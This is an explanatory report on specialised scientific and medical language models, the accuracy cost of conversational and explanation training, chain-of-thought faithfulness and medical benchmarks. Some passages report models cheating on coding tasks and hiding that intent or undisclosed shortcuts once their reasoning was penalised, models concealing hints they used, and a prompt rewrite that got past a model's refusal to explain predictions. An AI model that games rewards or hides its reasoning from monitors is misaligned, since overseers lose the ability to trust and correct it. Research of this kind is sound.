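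This result may not carry over to TxGemma. Bethune and colleagues tested models with at most 1.27 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on at most 30 million distinct tokens. They also measured how well the models predicted general text, which is a different skill from answering questions.

Chat may have needed more general data because it started from a base model, which had to learn to converse rather than just retain that ability. Wang and colleagues describe the general data as both retaining and introducing conversational abilities.

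Predict could still sometimes hold something like a conversation. When the researchers began with "Tell me about the blood-brain barrier", it wrote a long, organised answer about cells and transport mechanisms. In the dialogue that began with a standard task prompt, however, it went back to answering "(B)" by the third reply. Predict had evidently kept some ability to write prose after training, and the familiar format seems to have triggered the short answers.

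Cutting the share of specialised data in training can reduce accuracy disproportionately. According to *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), a model with limited capacity may learn almost nothing from a dataset dense with facts until the dataset's share of training passes a threshold that depends on the model's size. Small models are at particular risk, and tests on them may not predict how a large model will respond to the same mixture.

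Developers in other fields have faced the same choice. *EVE* (2026) describes a 24-billion-parameter model for Earth science. Training it on a larger share of Earth-science data raised its scores in the field but weakened its tool use and structured reasoning. The developers mixed in general data and then averaged the weights of ten training runs with different trade-offs between these abilities. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (2026) describes training in two stages, with general data cut to 25 percent in the second, and claims there was no trade-off in competence.

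### What Chat's explanations are worth

Chat explained its blood-brain barrier prediction after giving the answer, and Google's sample code produces the same order. The code limits the first reply to eight tokens, which is enough for "(B)" but not for any reasoning, and then asks the model to explain its answer.

Part of Chat's explanation does not fit the molecule. It attributes the molecule's solubility in fat partly to "a long alkyl chain" (a string of carbon atoms), but the longest such chain outside the rings has three carbons and ends in a hydroxyl group, which tends to make a molecule more soluble in water. A chemist could see the mismatch from the structure, but a reader who does not know the notation would have no reason to doubt the explanation.

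The example does not test whether the answer depended on the properties Chat named, so it does not establish that the explanations are, as Wang and colleagues call them, a window into the model's decision-making. They also caution that the explanations are correlations and not necessarily causal.

Researchers can test that dependence when the reasons come before the prediction. *Multi-Granular Rationale-Guided Molecular LLM for Property Prediction* (2026) describes MR-MoL, a model that first receives a list of the molecule's parts, each tagged as raising or lowering the property to be predicted. When the researchers reversed the tags, the AUROC fell below 0.5 on both yes/no datasets they tried, one of which concerned the blood-brain barrier. The model was therefore using the tags, although its predictions did not fully reverse and other information also influenced them.

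Chat at first refused to explain its predictions about clinical trials and directed the user to other sources. The researchers got around this by rewriting the prompt to ask for five steps of reasoning before the answer and a discussion of the specific drug and disease. They also replaced the closing word "Answer" with "Reasoning". Chat then wrote five steps about an ovarian cancer drug and predicted that the drug would pass a phase 1 trial.

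Wang and colleagues suggest that Chat's occasional inability to explain a prediction shows the limits of its knowledge. But the new prompt gave the model no further facts about the drug, so the refusal more likely reflected how the model tends to respond. Much of Chat's reasoning was also general enough to apply to almost any new cancer drug. It wrote that ovarian cancer has few treatments, that it had no specific information about the drug's toxicity, and that drugs usually undergo other tests before a phase 1 trial.

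The five-step explanation is also much more persuasive than Chat's accuracy on such questions justifies. Chat's AUROC for phase 1 trials was 0.557, almost the same as the 0.553 of Gemma-2 without therapeutic training. Those scores came from prompts that asked only for an answer, and Chat might do better or worse when it reasons first. Until someone measures its accuracy when it does, a chemist has little reason to trust the conclusion.

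### Using the predictor as a tool

A developer can let a conversational model call a predictor instead of training one model to do both jobs. Wang and colleagues built Agentic-Tx this way, using Gemini 2.5, a general language model from Google. Agentic-Tx has 18 tools, including web search, chemical databases and several kinds of TxGemma prediction. Gemini reasons about the request, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it can reply.

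Predict loses no accuracy under this arrangement because it doesn't have to converse. The user still depends on Gemini to choose the right tool, enter the right molecule and report the result correctly.

In one example, the researchers asked Agentic-Tx which of two molecules was the better drug candidate. It looked up both and found that the second was less soluble in fat. It then ran the toxicity tool on only the second molecule, and the tool returned "not toxic" without a probability or a reason. Agentic-Tx recommended the second molecule, citing its lower solubility in fat and the toxicity result. The toxicity result was no reason to prefer the second molecule, because Agentic-Tx had not tested the first for toxicity.

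A user can find this gap because the system records each tool call and its result, but the record cannot show why Predict classified the molecule as non-toxic. If the user asked, Gemini could write a reasonable answer from its general knowledge of chemistry, but Predict might have relied on something else. The agent can therefore describe accurately how it used a prediction while only guessing at the reasons behind it. Chat's reasons come from the same model as its answer, but that does not guarantee that they reflect how the model reached it.

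One remedy is to give the agent a second tool that explains the predictor, such as the post hoc methods used on other opaque models. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) describes such an assistant for heart health. Its developers tested whether language models called the right tool, and whether they called none when none was needed. A version of Gemma 4 did best overall and had a median response time of 2.0 seconds. Any faults in the explanation method still affect the assistant's explanations.

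Benchmark scores give little evidence of how much the predictor contributes to Agentic-Tx. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system scored between 0.7 and 2.2 percentage points higher than Gemini alone on four sets of chemistry and biology questions. One of those sets has only 47 questions, so its 2.2-point gain is about one question. The system's tools also include literature and web searches, and the researchers did not report results with only the TxGemma predictions removed.

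### Other scientific models

The chemistry model ether0 is a clearer case of a model losing conversational ability during training. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) started from a version of Mistral Small that could already follow instructions and converse. They trained it with reinforcement learning on 640,730 chemistry problems and supervised training on worked solutions. They report that the intensive reinforcement learning removed the model's general instruction following and chat, including its ability to hold conversations of several turns. They don't give before-and-after scores, so the size of the loss is unknown.

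The reward for most problems was

reward = format × accuracy

Both terms are 1 or 0, so a correct molecule in the wrong format received no reward. The reward enforced only the instruction about how to mark the reasoning and the answer, not a user's request for a short reply or a particular language.

Although ether0 lost its ability to converse, it still wrote out its reasoning. Narayanan and colleagues trained a version on the same kind of data with the reasoning removed, and it did worse on most tasks. Reasoning helped considerably when the model had to propose a molecule with a given formula, but showed no clear benefit when it had to change a molecule's solubility. A model that no longer follows ordinary requests can therefore still write out reasoning that improves its accuracy. These results do not show how faithfully the reasoning described the model's choices.

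Mistral Small could also call tools, but the researchers did not train ether0 to do so and left the combination to future work. Another agent could still call ether0 as a tool.

Bernama's *Google Launches Open Model Gemma 4* (2026) reports the release of a model two generations newer than TxGemma's base, but in August 2026 Google's documentation still listed only TxGemma 1.0.0, built on Gemma 2. Perozzi's *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* describes a later Gemma-based model for biology, but that model analyses individual cells and is not a direct successor to TxGemma. A newer base model might lose less accuracy when trained to converse, but the TxGemma results cannot show whether it would.

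A model with specialised training can still predict more accurately than much larger general models. *Rigorous Evaluation of Large Language Models for Malaria Drug Discovery* (Ajala, Ashimiyu-Abdusalam and Adesina, 2026) tested models on molecules that differed substantially from those in the training data. TxGemma-9B reached an AUROC of 0.731 after fine-tuning on malaria data. With only a few solved examples in the prompt, it scored 0.499, no better than guessing. Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, both since superseded, scored about 0.53 and 0.59 under similar conditions.

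TxGemma had already been trained on 66 therapeutic tasks, but it still needed further fine-tuning to screen for malaria drugs. The earlier training did give the fine-tuned model an advantage over an ordinary Gemma-2 of the same size. If a laboratory fine-tunes the Chat version on its own narrow data, it may weaken the conversational ability that Google accepted lower accuracy to gain. The laboratory can avoid that risk by fine-tuning the Predict version and calling it as a tool, but it would then have no tested explanation of the predictions.

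## Whether a written explanation can be readable and true without costing accuracy

A laboratory that wants reasons as well as predictions needs a model whose rationales people can follow and whose answers depend on those rationales. Training that rewards only correct answers protects neither quality. Researchers have recovered some of each with little loss of accuracy, though mostly in small models and on tasks where a program can check the answer.

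### Correct answers in unreadable solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, measured how this training affects human readers. Working at OpenAI, they first fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family lightly on mathematical text, including human-written solutions. They then used reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems and rewarded only a correct final answer. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer because the model solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

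To measure legibility, the researchers showed 75 people solutions from different stages of the model's training and gave them 45 seconds to decide whether each one was correct. Participants were not told whether their judgements were right and worked for no more than four hours, which limited the effects of practice and tiredness. The study collected 15,983 judgements. People took longer and made more mistakes on solutions from later in training. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the work, reports nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions. Legibility declined most steeply on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where readers most need to catch mistakes.

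Kirchner and colleagues tried to prevent this with a game between two models. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a verifier trained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute predicts whether each one is correct. The prover's aim is always to convince the verifier, but it should write correct solutions when assigned the helpful role and wrong ones when assigned the sneaky role. In each round, the researchers train a fresh verifier on a mixture that includes the latest sneaky solutions, so a trick that worked in one round tends to fail in the next.

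In the helpful role, the reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for attempts at the same problem:

reward = V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution is correct

reward = −V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution is wrong

reward = −1 if V′ ≤ 0

Suppose three attempts have V′ values of 2, 1 and −3. The first is correct and earns 2, while the second is wrong and earns −1. The third is correct but gets a low score from the verifier, so it also earns −1. Training therefore discourages a correct solution that is hard to check just as much as it discourages a fairly convincing wrong one. If the model can solve some problems only in ways that the verifier cannot check, its accuracy will fall.

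After several rounds, people judged the helpful solutions as reliably as those of the starting model. The model gained about half as much accuracy as it would have from training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the model's accuracy at 60 percent, compared with 80 percent from training for correctness alone, which would mean the starting model scored about 40 percent.

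The result also depended on the verifier's size. When the verifier had ten times less compute, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that other training settings would have fixed both problems.

They also warned that they might have overestimated the loss of accuracy, because the model had to solve the problem and convince the verifier in the same text. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a readable solution.

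Kim and Lee tried this with Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. They trained a solver only for correct answers and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier. Their results on school mathematics were:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained for correctness and checkability | 22.3% |

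The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8 percent of cases, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translations, though they observed that the solutions generally became shorter and better structured. The 35-point loss in the last row is much larger than the loss Kirchner and colleagues found. Kim and Lee suggest that this may be partly because that model had no room to reason before it wrote its solution.

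### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the cost of one language

The Chinese company DeepSeek met a similar problem in a far larger model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company trained from a base model by reinforcement learning, without worked solutions to copy. Training rewarded correct answers and the use of markers around the reasoning. The model's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, the two main languages of the base model's training data.

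For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for staying in one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

If a correct answer earns 1 point and the share of reasoning in English is added to that, a correct answer with 60 percent of its reasoning in English scores 1.6, and one reasoned entirely in English scores 2. A wrong answer reasoned entirely in English scores 1, which is less than a correct answer reasoned partly in English.

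DeepSeek tested the effect of this reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. The reward kept the model's language consistent during training, whereas the model mixed languages more and more without it. The mathematics score was about the same with the reward and the coding score was slightly lower, so readability in this narrow sense had little effect on accuracy.

The company's full recipe changed much more than the language. It began with supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then added reinforcement learning with the language reward, and later added general data and further training. The scores at four points were:

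| Test | R1-Zero | After readable examples | After reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

DeepSeek attributes the fall in the second column to the small number of examples. The final model recovered on AIME and followed instructions far better than R1-Zero, but it still scored 9.3 points lower than R1-Zero on the other mathematics competition and 4.3 points lower on science questions. The models differ in too many ways to tell how much of these gaps readability caused.

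### Whether unreadable reasoning is unavoidable

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argue that some loss is unavoidable. They use "language drift" for a model's move away from the way people write, and define it as

drift = average over prompts of KL(human distribution, model distribution)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in the replay method for fine-tuning. Here it is large when the model gives a low probability to text that people would write.

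They prove that a reward for correct final answers puts no upper limit on drift, because the reasoning can change in any way that leaves the answers right. Supervised fine-tuning does limit drift, because the model must stay close to a fixed set of examples. They also prove that for any cap on drift, a looser cap allows a higher reward. They conclude that developers cannot keep reasoning readable at the frontier of what models can do without harming performance.

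The last proof supports a weaker conclusion than that. Suppose people answer a question correctly 80 percent of the time, and a model writes the same reasoning as people but answers correctly 99.9 percent of the time. Its drift is 0.88. At 99.9999 percent, its drift is 2.26, and drift grows without limit as the model's error rate approaches zero, even though its reasoning remains fully readable.

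Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that when people usually fail at a problem, a model that pairs typical human reasoning with the right answer must have changed what the reasoning means. But a model could also write a clear, correct solution that people rarely find. This would count as drift too, since the definition measures distance from typical human writing, not how hard the text is to read. The proof also does not establish how much reward a model would lose under a given cap, and Sullivan and Koller accept that the loss may be negligible on some tasks.

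In their experiments, drift was greater under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning when the model could not already do the task and had to learn new behaviour. One small model, solving a problem about grooming a dog, referred to the cost of the grooming as the cost of the dog. Models trained separately on the same data also drifted in different ways, so one may not be able to read another's reasoning.

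Sullivan and Koller also cite Jose (2025), who found that leading reasoning models sometimes wrote nonsensical passages and did considerably worse when he removed them. The passages may have carried useful information that a readable version would need to preserve. The models might also have done worse because the edited text was unlike what they normally write.

Ordinary language does not guarantee legibility either. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that each line of a solution can make sense while the whole skips steps that only a stronger model could fill in. A reward for consistent language would not detect such a gap, but Kirchner and colleagues' timed readers might notice it.

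### Testing whether an answer depends on its reasoning

A readable rationale may be unrelated to how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model writes 200 words of reasoning and then chooses option C. In a truncation test, researchers cut the reasoning after 50 words and make the model answer without writing more. If it still chooses C with the same confidence, the other 150 words probably made little difference. In a corruption test, researchers insert an error into the reasoning, such as a wrong number in a calculation. If the answer does not change, it probably did not depend on that step.

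Researchers can also replace the reasoning with meaningless filler to see whether the model benefits only from the extra computation, or reword it to see whether the exact phrasing matters. Another test plants a hint in the question, such as a note that an expert prefers option B. If the model switches to B without mentioning the note, its rationale has left out the real reason. According to *TRACE* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models disclosed the hints they had used in only a minority of cases.

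Each test can mislead. A model might work out the answer internally before it writes anything, then set out the steps it used. It would fail the truncation test even though its explanation was accurate. A model's answer might also depend on the text, but with the words carrying information other than their ordinary meaning. That model would pass, but a reader would misunderstand its explanation.

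### What training does to faithfulness

Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared language models before and after fine-tuning on particular tasks. To test faithfulness, meaning whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, they stopped the reasoning early, reworded it or replaced it with filler. Faithfulness fell after fine-tuning, on average across four datasets. One plausible reason is that a model with enough practice at a task can answer directly, so its written reasoning no longer affects the answer.

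A larger experiment supports this explanation for reinforcement learning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small instruction-tuned models on 40 kinds of puzzle and rewarded only correct answers. They truncated the reasoning after every token and computed

causal importance = average over k of JS(pₖ, p_T)

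p_T is the probability that the model gives its answer after the full reasoning of T tokens, and pₖ is the probability after only the first k. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the difference between the two and is zero when they are equal. Suppose the full reasoning gives a probability of 0.95. If the probability is already 0.95 at the first token, causal importance is 0. If it stays at 0.25, the probability of picking that answer at random from four options, until the end, causal importance is about 0.29 with natural logarithms.

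Yu and colleagues also measured sufficiency, which is closer to legibility. They deleted the answer from the reasoning and asked another model, GPT-4o mini, to work out the answer twice, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning is sufficient if both attempts give the same answer. Reasoning can pass this test with several steps missing, so a low score is strong evidence that the text is vague.

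For Qwen2.5-3B, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. At the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. In geometry problems, the reasoning contained actual slopes and equations, and both measures rose. In problems about rearranging a grid of numbers, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a general plan that nobody could use to reproduce the answer.

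Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks with smaller gains, they tended to fall. Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer without writing out any reasoning. On the tasks where both measures had ended up low, this was about as accurate as answering with reasoning, or more accurate. The model had evidently learned to solve these puzzles without relying on the reasoning it wrote.

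This loss of faithfulness was avoidable. A little supervised fine-tuning on good reasoning before the reinforcement learning raised both measures. Adding causal importance and sufficiency to the reward also raised them, without worked examples, and the resulting models were as accurate as those rewarded only for correct answers. The main experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters. A much larger model might respond differently because it can do more of the work internally.

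Fine-tuning can also make explanations less correct, which is different from making them less faithful. In *I know myself better, but not really greatly*, Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked language models to judge whether a person or a language model had written a text, and to explain their answer. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B for this classification on 10,000 human texts and 10,000 texts from a Llama model. They scored the classifications and the explanations by F1, with people judging whether each explanation was correct. The table shows how these scores changed, in points, after fine-tuning.

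| Source of the machine-written texts | Classification | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.29 | −2.17 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.04 | −2.23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.16 | −1.35 |
| Llama 3.3 8B | +0.19 | −3.20 |
| Qwen2-72B | −5.83 | −6.02 |
| Qwen2-7B | −4.31 | −6.50 |

Explanations became worse on all six datasets, although the datasets are not independent because they share their human texts. Accuracy barely rose on three datasets and fell on the other three, so the study does not show a trade-off between accuracy and the quality of explanations.

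Explanations were often wrong even without fine-tuning. GPT-4o correctly identified 78 of 100 human texts, but the annotators rejected its explanations for 37 of those 78. In one example, a model took grammatical errors as a sign of machine writing, though people make such errors more often than models do. The annotators, three of the researchers, judged only whether the explanations were correct, not whether they were faithful.

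Directly rewarding or penalising the content of a model's reasoning can make that reasoning less faithful. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed that it intended to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating, so they recommend against strong training pressure on the reasoning. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports a similar result from a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in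 its reasoning.

The rewards that Yu and colleagues used are different, because they depend on what happens to the answer when the reasoning changes. A model cannot make its reasoning more causally important just by leaving out a sentence that reveals a shortcut. But nobody has shown that such a reward would make a model disclose its shortcuts, and it might not, because an answer can depend heavily on reasoning that omits one of the answer's causes.

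### When explaining helps prediction

If writing explanations made predictions more accurate, developers would not have to sacrifice accuracy to get them. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, found such a benefit in the narrow task of rating conversations for naturalness, completeness and staying on topic. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on six datasets, each with 10,000 conversations for training and 5,000 for testing. One version learned only the scores, while the other also learned an explanation of each score.

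The explanations made the predicted scores more accurate in all 18 combinations of dataset and quality. When the model was trained on a mixture of the six datasets, explanations reduced its mean squared error for naturalness by a third, from 0.0175 to 0.0117. Those errors come from 500 conversations on which two human experts had agreed. Other language models produced the training scores and explanations, so the experiment partly measures how well a small model can imitate larger ones.

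The benefit usually carried over to new kinds of conversation. However, a model trained on one set of chatbot conversations did worse on film dialogue if it had learned explanations, with an error of 0.0226 compared with 0.0176 without them. Shah and colleagues mention this as the only exception for naturalness, but their results contain two smaller ones.

In another test, random words replaced the explanations. Random dictionary words helped little and made some results slightly worse. Random words drawn from the real explanations worked better than no explanation, but not as well as the real text. A random list of words contains no argument, so part of the benefit must come from something other than reasoning. The words may have helped the model learn which features of a conversation mattered, since explanations of low scores would often contain words like "repetitive". They may also have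 reduced overfitting, because models trained only on the scores often began to do worse on new conversations after one pass through the data.

Shah and colleagues show that explanations are useful training material, but not that the model uses its stated reasons when it predicts. Explanations of 25 to 50 words gave most of the benefit, and explanations of the model's confidence worked about as well as explanations of the score.

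The result was different for medical images. In *Med-R1*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to answer questions about eight kinds of image, including X-rays and retinal photographs. A version trained to answer without writing any reasoning was more accurate than the version that reasoned first, on both familiar and new kinds of image, and needed less training. Lai and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning and how well it suits the field matter more than whether the model reasons at all.

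The two studies differ in the task and the source of the explanations, so their results do not conflict. Shah and colleagues supplied explanations from several larger models. In Med-R1, the reward was for the answer, and the small model had to develop useful medical reasoning by itself. Images may also be harder to reason about in words. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of a face, which people recognise easily without being able to explain why it belongs to a particular person. A model that first describes a scan in words may lose detail or introduce a mistake, and then base its answer on that flawed description.

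Reasoning is most likely to help when a task has intermediate steps that the model can write down and use, as in Yu and colleagues' geometry problems and the molecular formula problems on which reasoning helped ether0. Reasoning did not help on many of Yu and colleagues' other puzzles. A developer can test whether it helps on a particular task by training the same model with and without reasoning and comparing the accuracy.

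### Reasons that produce an answer and reasons added to it

A rationale that produces the answer can raise or lower accuracy, because changing the text changes the prediction. A rationale added afterwards leaves the answer as it was, so it need not reduce accuracy. TxGemma-Chat explained its blood-brain prediction after making it, and a separate language model does the same when it writes an explanation for a decision model, which returns only probabilities. Kim and Lee's translator also writes its explanation after the solver has answered. They call it "faithful" when it keeps the solver's answer, but it could do so while replacing every step that led to that answer.

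A rationale written before the answer may not have produced that answer. On the 18 tasks where causal importance ended below 0.1, Yu and colleagues' model wrote its reasoning first, but its answer was largely determined before the reasoning began.

For a mathematics problem, it may not matter to the reader whether the explanation shows how the model found its answer. Kirchner and colleagues point out that a legible solution lets someone check whether the answer is correct either way. A valid proof remains valid even if a translator wrote it after the model found the answer.

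A reader cannot check a prediction from an X-ray in this way. A model might correctly describe a shadow in the left lung but base its prediction on the word "portable" in the image, as in the network that Rudin discusses. The reader would then not learn from the explanation that the model might fail at a hospital with different equipment.

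## How specialised models are tested in medicine

A hospital choosing a model needs to know how often the model is right, whether it does what staff ask, and whether its stated reasons are the real ones. Most published tests of medical language models measure only accuracy, often with exam questions.

### What an examination score leaves out

MedQA, one of the most widely used tests, uses questions from the US medical licensing examination. Each question describes a patient and offers a few possible answers, and the model gets a point for choosing the right letter. Adding an explanation, whether sound or false, doesn't change the score. No question asks for a two-sentence explanation that a patient could understand, or for a note in the hospital's own format. A model can therefore lose the ability to explain and follow instructions during training and still keep its score. Small models that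 Shi and colleagues fine-tuned on biomedical facts showed a similar pattern, keeping their MMLU scores while their IFEval scores collapsed.

*The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Bedi and colleagues that covered 519 studies of language models in health care. Of these studies, 44.5 percent tested medical knowledge, for example with licensing exam questions, and 5 percent used real patient data.

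Few studies of medical language models follow their real use. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research 2023 to 2026*, mapped 11,628 records in the PubMed database, including reviews and commentaries. Only 296 (2.5 percent) had a randomised, controlled or prospective design, and 84 were randomised trials. The median randomised trial tested a model that was 21 months old at publication. Models built for biomedicine accounted for 1.6 percent of all mentions of models, so the literature contains little about specialised models.

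Bin Tareaf and colleagues also looked at which themes appear together in a paper's title and abstract. They found two clusters that share few papers, one that includes methods of adapting models and another that includes explainability and calibration. Researchers who specialise a model for medicine therefore probably seldom report how this affected its explanations or its stated probabilities, although the analysis did not cover the full texts.

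Even as a measure of knowledge, a multiple-choice score depends heavily on whether the model sees the answer options. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested models on MedQA and three other question sets. On three of the four sets, they also hid the options and had another language model judge the free-text answers. The average accuracy of twelve models fell from 82.3 percent with the options to 50.9 percent without them.

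Guessing accounts for part of the difference. If a model knows the answers to 50.9 percent of the questions and picks at random from four options on the rest, it scores

50.9 + 49.1 / 4 = 63.2 percent

The remaining 19 points must come from other ways the options help, such as letting a model rule out wrong answers. Some of the fall may also come from marking defensible answers wrong, because a question about the best next step can have several once the options are removed.

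The two medical models in the study are MedGemma 4B and 27B, Google's medical versions of its Gemma models. Both did well in the ordinary format. MedGemma 27B scored 84.7 percent over all four sets, slightly ahead of Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which are each more than ten times its size. But the MedGemma models also lost the most accuracy when the answer options were removed. On the three sets tested this way, the 4B model fell by 40.0 points and the 27B model by 37.6, from about 86 to 48.5 percent. The costs per correct answer that Nananukul and Kejriwal report imply roughly 54 percent for Llama 4 Maverick and 57 percent for Mistral Large 3, which would put both ahead of MedGemma 27B.

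Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that models trained on medical data rely more on the answer choices, but the evidence is mixed. On MedBullets, a set of harder clinical cases, two general models lost more accuracy than either MedGemma model. Nananukul and Kejriwal also did not test the Gemma models from which Google built MedGemma, and these might have lost just as much.

Memorising the questions explains little of MedGemma's good examination scores. When shown only the answer options, the two MedGemma models reconstructed the hidden question in 15.5 and 17.9 percent of cases, compared with 26.8 percent for the best general model. Every model got most of its correct answers on questions it could not reconstruct.

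### Scoring the whole reply

A test that scores free text can measure more. The best-known example in medicine is HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations, and doctors wrote a separate list of criteria for judging the reply to each. The criteria fall under five axes:

- accuracy: the facts are right;
- completeness: nothing important is missing;
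- communication quality: the reply is clear and suits the reader;
- context awareness: the reply fits the user's situation, and asks for missing information where necessary;
- instruction following: the reply does what the user asked, for example by keeping to a given format.

Each criterion carries a weight, which is negative if it describes a mistake. Another language model decides which criteria the reply meets, and the score is

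score = sum of the weights of all criteria met / sum of the positive weights

with anything below 0 counted as 0. Suppose a user asks about a nosebleed that has lasted an hour. The criteria might be sending the user to emergency care (10 points), asking about blood-thinning drugs (6), using plain language (4) and recommending aspirin (−8). A reply that sends the user to hospital in plain language but also recommends aspirin scores (10 + 4 − 8) / 20 = 0.3. A model that could only name the right diagnosis would score 0.

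Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a similar test, LiveMedBench, from 2,756 real cases posted in online communities where verified doctors answer questions. They add new cases every week so that models cannot have seen them all in training. Language models turned the doctors' advice into 16,702 criteria. These criteria cover the same axes as HealthBench's, except that safety replaces instruction following, so a high score on LiveMedBench is not evidence that a model follows its user's instructions.

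They compared four older general models on both tests. All scores are percentages, and HealthBench Hard is a subset of difficult conversations.

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | LiveMedBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52 | 19 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 | 16 | 13.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35 | 2 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 0 | 5.1 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks third on HealthBench and first on LiveMedBench, so even tests of the same design can rank models differently. All four models have since been superseded. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 38 models that Yan and colleagues tested, at 39.2 percent, and it also has several successors.

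These low scores can understate the quality of a reply, because it loses points for leaving out advice that a particular doctor gave, even if it offers something equally good. Two physicians checked a sample of 50 cases and approved more than 90 percent of the grading criteria. The automatic scores for whole replies correlated at 0.54 with the physicians' own, which is good enough to compare averages over thousands of cases but not to judge a single reply.

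The scores on separate axes are more useful here than the total. The table shows how often three models failed a criterion, in percent. Baichuan M3 is a medical model and the other two are general.

| Axis | GPT-5.2 | GPT-OSS 120B | Baichuan M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.5 | 45.5 | 44.0 |
| Completeness | 49.6 | 55.2 | 64.0 |
| Communication quality | 50.4 | 57.2 | 67.0 |
| Context awareness | 48.3 | 56.4 | 59.6 |
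| Safety | 38.2 | 45.0 | 48.4 |

Baichuan M3, a medical model, and GPT-OSS 120B have almost the same total score, at 25.6 and 25.0 percent. Baichuan M3 failed slightly fewer accuracy criteria, but its failure rate on communication criteria was about 10 points higher. A trade-off between accuracy and usable replies would produce this pattern, as would many other differences between the two models, which come from different companies and are built on different base models.

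Even the top models frequently gave advice without asking for missing information. Yan and colleagues also had a language model sort the 100 worst replies of each leading model by cause. Between 35 and 48 percent failed mainly because they did not tailor the advice to the patient, for instance by ignoring another illness. Missing knowledge and invented facts each accounted for at most 8 percent. Licensing questions can miss this weakness because they supply the relevant facts about the patient and few others.

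A test with a single reply can check whether a model asks a question, but not what it does with the answer. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe multi-step tests such as MedChain, in which a second program plays the patient and the model has to draw out scattered facts over five stages of care. They also introduce MR-Bench, which uses hospital data to test models on real clinical decisions, and report that even advanced models do much worse on it than on examinations. They warn that scores for open-ended replies can depend on which language model grades them.

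### Medical models and the models they came from

To measure the effect of specialisation, researchers have to test the same model before and after it, but few do. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared seven medical language models with the general models they were based on. They chose the best prompt for each model separately, so that a prompt that suited one model would not put the other at a disadvantage. With three solved examples in the prompt, the medical version was significantly better in 12.1 percent of comparisons, significantly worse in 38.2 percent and tied in 49.8 percent.

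All of these comparisons used medical questions with fixed answers, the format in which a medical model should do best. If specialisation does not raise accuracy even on these questions, it brings no benefit to offset any loss in the model's ability to converse or follow instructions.

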